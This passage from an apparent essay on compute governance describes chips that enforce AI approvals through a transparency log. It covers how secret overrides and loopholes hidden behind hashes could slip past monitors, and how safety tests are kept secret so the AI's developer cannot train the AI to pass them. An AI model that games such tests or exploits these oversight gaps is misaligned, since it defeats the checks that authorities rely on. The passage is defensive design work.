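An unlogged override should therefore only extend an approval that the chip already has. It might give the cluster a single 14-day extension, which the chip would record in protected memory. The chip could then refuse the next bundle unless the override appeared among the log's new entries. Someone could still extend an approval secretly, but only for a short time, and they would have to reveal the override to keep the cluster running after that.

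### What monitors can learn from a hash

If an entry contains only hashes, monitors would notice an unexpected approval, but a loophole in an expected one could escape them.

Putting the documents themselves in the log is better than relying on the authorities' promise to publish them, which the chip can't check. A proof checker as short as Metamath's would easily fit, and a specification probably would too. The chip reads all the entries anyway, so it can take the specification and the checker from the log and refuse any that aren't there. Monitors could then run the checker on proofs they know to be false, and test whether an obviously dangerous program satisfies the specification. Witnesses don't read the entries, so monitors should raise an alarm if the log's operator publishes a checkpoint but withholds some of the entries.

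The log should contain the checker's source code and build instructions, so that monitors can rebuild the checker as they can the ArmoredWitness's firmware. They may still miss a subtle mistake. A specification can also be too weak even when nobody is being deceptive. Petrie and colleagues note that malicious intent isn't a technical property a chip can observe, and that many safety properties are still too vague to express as formal rules.

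Some documents also need to stay secret for a time. Petrie and colleagues describe safety tests that a chip could run without showing them to the AI's developer, who might otherwise train the AI to pass them. The log could contain a hash of these tests, and the authorities could publish them once they had been replaced. Until then, monitors would have to rely on experts whom the authorities had allowed to read the tests.
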